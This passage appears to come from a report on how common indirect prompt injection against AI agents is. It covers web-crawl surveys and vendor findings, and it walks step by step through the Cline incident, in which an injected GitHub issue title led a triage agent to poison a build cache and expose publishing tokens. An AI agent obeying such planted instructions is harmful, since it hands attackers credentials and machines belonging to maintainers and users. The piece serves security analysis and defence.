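Of the 13 attempts to obtain data, nine were for a system's hidden instructions and only four were for other secrets. The most common target was software that collects web pages in bulk, and many site owners apparently just wanted to spoil what it collected.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed such text when summarising a page, in 5,200 trials across 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8 per cent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input kept the page's structure, which can indicate that a sentence came from a comment or a hidden element. The trials measured compliance rather than data theft, because the models had no private data and no way to send it out.

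This count might miss careful attacks. The EchoLeak email was worded like a request to an employee, so a search for stock phrases would probably have missed it. Ayush Paul's site showed its hostile text only to Claude, so an archive's crawler would have stored a harmless page. The count also leaves out attacks in private emails and support tickets, which don't reach a public web archive.

In April 2026 Google reported on its search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages each. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the number of injections is unknown.

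The malicious category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. The 32 per cent rise therefore suggests growing interest but does not show that theft has increased.

### What security companies have detected

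Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, is based on web pages that Palo Alto Networks' systems had flagged. It describes 12 cases of prompt injection and 22 techniques for wording or hiding the injected text. The most common aims were to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), to destroy data (14.2 per cent) and to get past AI content moderation (9.5 per cent). Unit 42 doesn't give the total behind these percentages, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

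Unit 42 concludes that attackers are using such injections as weapons, whereas Google mostly saw experiments and pranks. They differ partly because they classify injections differently. Unit 42 grades an injection by the harm it would cause if an agent obeyed, so a command in a page's code for agents to delete their database counts as critical. Google considered a similar command unlikely to work. Neither can tell from an injection's text alone whether its author expected an agent to obey.

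The clearest sign of criminal intent in Unit 42's collection is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. Its author hid instructions to approve the advert, apparently aimed at an AI advert checker, and repeated them in 24 different ways. Other pages contained instructions for an agent to pay for something, in one case $5,000. Only one of the 12 cases was an attempt to get private information, a company's contact details. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the glasses page fooled an advert checker in real use.

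The security company Check Point reported phishing emails containing invisible text meant to get them past AI email filters. These are real attempts by criminals, but they only require the filter to misclassify a message. Any theft happens later, if the recipient falls for the email.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) records the steepest rise. Detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of the prompts the company observed. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection, since text hidden in documents tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chatbot. In a press release, the company called the rise consistent with indirect injection becoming "a routine attack path".

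That inference is weak. Agents routinely read long documents, so wider use of agents would give a filter more long text to flag even if attackers did nothing new. The detection rate is also low enough for false alarms to matter. If the filter wrongly flagged half a per cent of harmless prompts, mistakes would account for about half of May's detections. The summary omits how many prompts the company observed and how many detections it checked by hand, and agents may not have obeyed the injections that were detected.

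Commercial manipulation is easier to document than theft because the injected text often names the product it promotes. One site had 541 injections telling AI systems to treat it as the authoritative source on its subject. An assistant that saved such a claim might repeat it for weeks, but these studies examined web pages and prompts, not what assistants had stored.

Check Point describes text planted in configuration files that agents load in every session. In those cases, the attacker is the agent's own user, who plants the text to bypass a commercial model's safeguards. This is a jailbreak, though it uses the same kind of storage as a delayed attack.

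### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. In December 2025 its developers set up Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that any GitHub user could open a report and that Claude could run shell commands while analysing it. Each bug report's title went straight into Claude's prompt.

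*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how a title could lead to the theft of Cline's publishing credentials. The agent could read the project's code but not change it, and the only secret directly exposed to it was Cline's key for using Claude. However, it shared a cache (a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published a new version of Cline every night. If a title led Claude to install the attacker's program, the program could replace files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and run the attacker's code, which could read the publishing tokens, and those tokens could also publish ordinary releases.

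Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline. He got no substantive reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The company then replaced its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which programmers install packages. The management page showed no active tokens, so the developers thought they had finished.

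On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw. Cline replaced it after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites the security blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, because download counts can include repeats and automated installations.

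Cline says that nobody accessed users' data and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. The confirmed harm is therefore the stolen credential, an unwanted agent on an unknown number of computers, and the cleanup. None of the accounts of the incident mentions financial losses.

The evidence that a prompt injection started the attack is strong but circumstantial. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an archive of public GitHub activity to recover a deleted bug report from 28 January. Its title contained an injection copied from tests Khan had run on a public copy of the project. The GitHub account that filed the report had copied Cline's repository 12 minutes earlier. Khan separately found signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. Neither Bargury nor Khan provides a log showing that Claude followed the instructions in the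 bug report's title, but Claude followed the injected instructions in all of Khan's tests.

Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter, because the added software was harmless and the same account had just probed a test repository where another company invited such attempts. But the people who installed the altered package hadn't agreed to a test.

The agent that sorted the reports had all three capabilities. It read titles written by strangers, it could reach the internet, and its environment held the key for using Claude. But the more valuable tokens were in a different job, so a reviewer who listed the agent's tools and secrets would have found the trifecta but badly underestimated what an attacker could steal.

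The agent also didn't read or send the publishing tokens itself. It only had to run a program, and ordinary malicious code could then read and send them. Willison's definition doesn't list the ability to run code, though Meta's rule covers it as a change of state. The cache worked much like memory in a delayed attack, since text read in one job took effect in another job where it was never read.

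Rizwan compares the original set-up to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since removed the agents that sorted its reports, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

### Was this the disaster Willison forecast?

Willison forecast a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026. The Cline incident resembles what he feared, and he called its attack chain "devious" in *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026). But the attack put an unwanted copy of a legitimate program on at most a few thousand machines, which falls well short of a disaster.

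The attack could have done far more damage, because programmers mostly use Cline as an extension to their code editor, and many editors install updates automatically. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that he had working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two stores that distribute the extension. Cline had replaced its tokens for both stores the day before. Its audit of every release since December found no other unauthorised version. If the thief had distributed malware through the extension before Cline replaced those tokens, Willison's forecast would probably have come true.

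Counting every crime that involves agents would overstate the number of known injection attacks. Check Point cites industry reports that one operator breached nine Mexican government agencies, using Claude Code to break in and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The theft was large, but the agents were following their user's instructions, not an outsider's, so the case isn't evidence about the trifecta.

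### Why so few thefts are known

Google's explanation is that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Indirect injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and even an agent that obeyed often couldn't carry out the attacker's task reliably. An ordinary phishing email may have been a better use of a criminal's time. The web counts support this explanation. The part of the web that Khodayari and colleagues searched has four known public injections asking for secrets, and models in tests obeyed at most 8 per cent of the time. Those injections should therefore produce almost no thefts, even without other defences. Google expects attempts to increase as agents become more valuable targets and attackers use their own agents to cut costs.

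Quick repairs probably help too. Vendors fixed most of the demonstrated flaws before criminals could copy them, but Cline left a reported flaw open for more than five weeks and somebody exploited it. Quick repairs can't be the whole explanation, though. No known theft resulted from the flaw that PromptArmor used against Claude Cowork, which was public for months before Anthropic closed it, or from the OpenClaw attack that Zenity demonstrated, which didn't rely on an ordinary flaw that could be patched.

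Poor detection is harder to assess because undetected thefts can't be counted, but the Cline case suggests that it matters. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had revoked every token and found no unauthorised release. It learned that a token was still active only when the thief used it to publish a package that anyone could inspect. He could have kept the theft secret by leaving the token unused. Bargury could reconstruct the attack because GitHub activity is public, whereas a company's email is private. In Nadia's case, the log would show the assistant sending an email, which it was allowed to do.

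Some companies may also keep quiet about thefts they know of, or report a data breach without mentioning that an agent was involved. Cline eventually published a frank account, but Bargury objected that its first advisory described an "unauthorized publication" of low severity. Security companies, however, have an incentive to publicize these attacks, because they sell protection against them.

For the open web, the best-supported explanation is that few capable attackers have tried. There is much less evidence about mailboxes and company systems, where undetected theft could be more common. A company could learn more about its own agents by leaving decoy credentials in the files they read, since any attempt to use one would reveal a theft. Some website operators already set similar traps for agents. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections of this kind, some of which tell a visiting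 agent to contact a particular address so that the operator knows it has obeyed.
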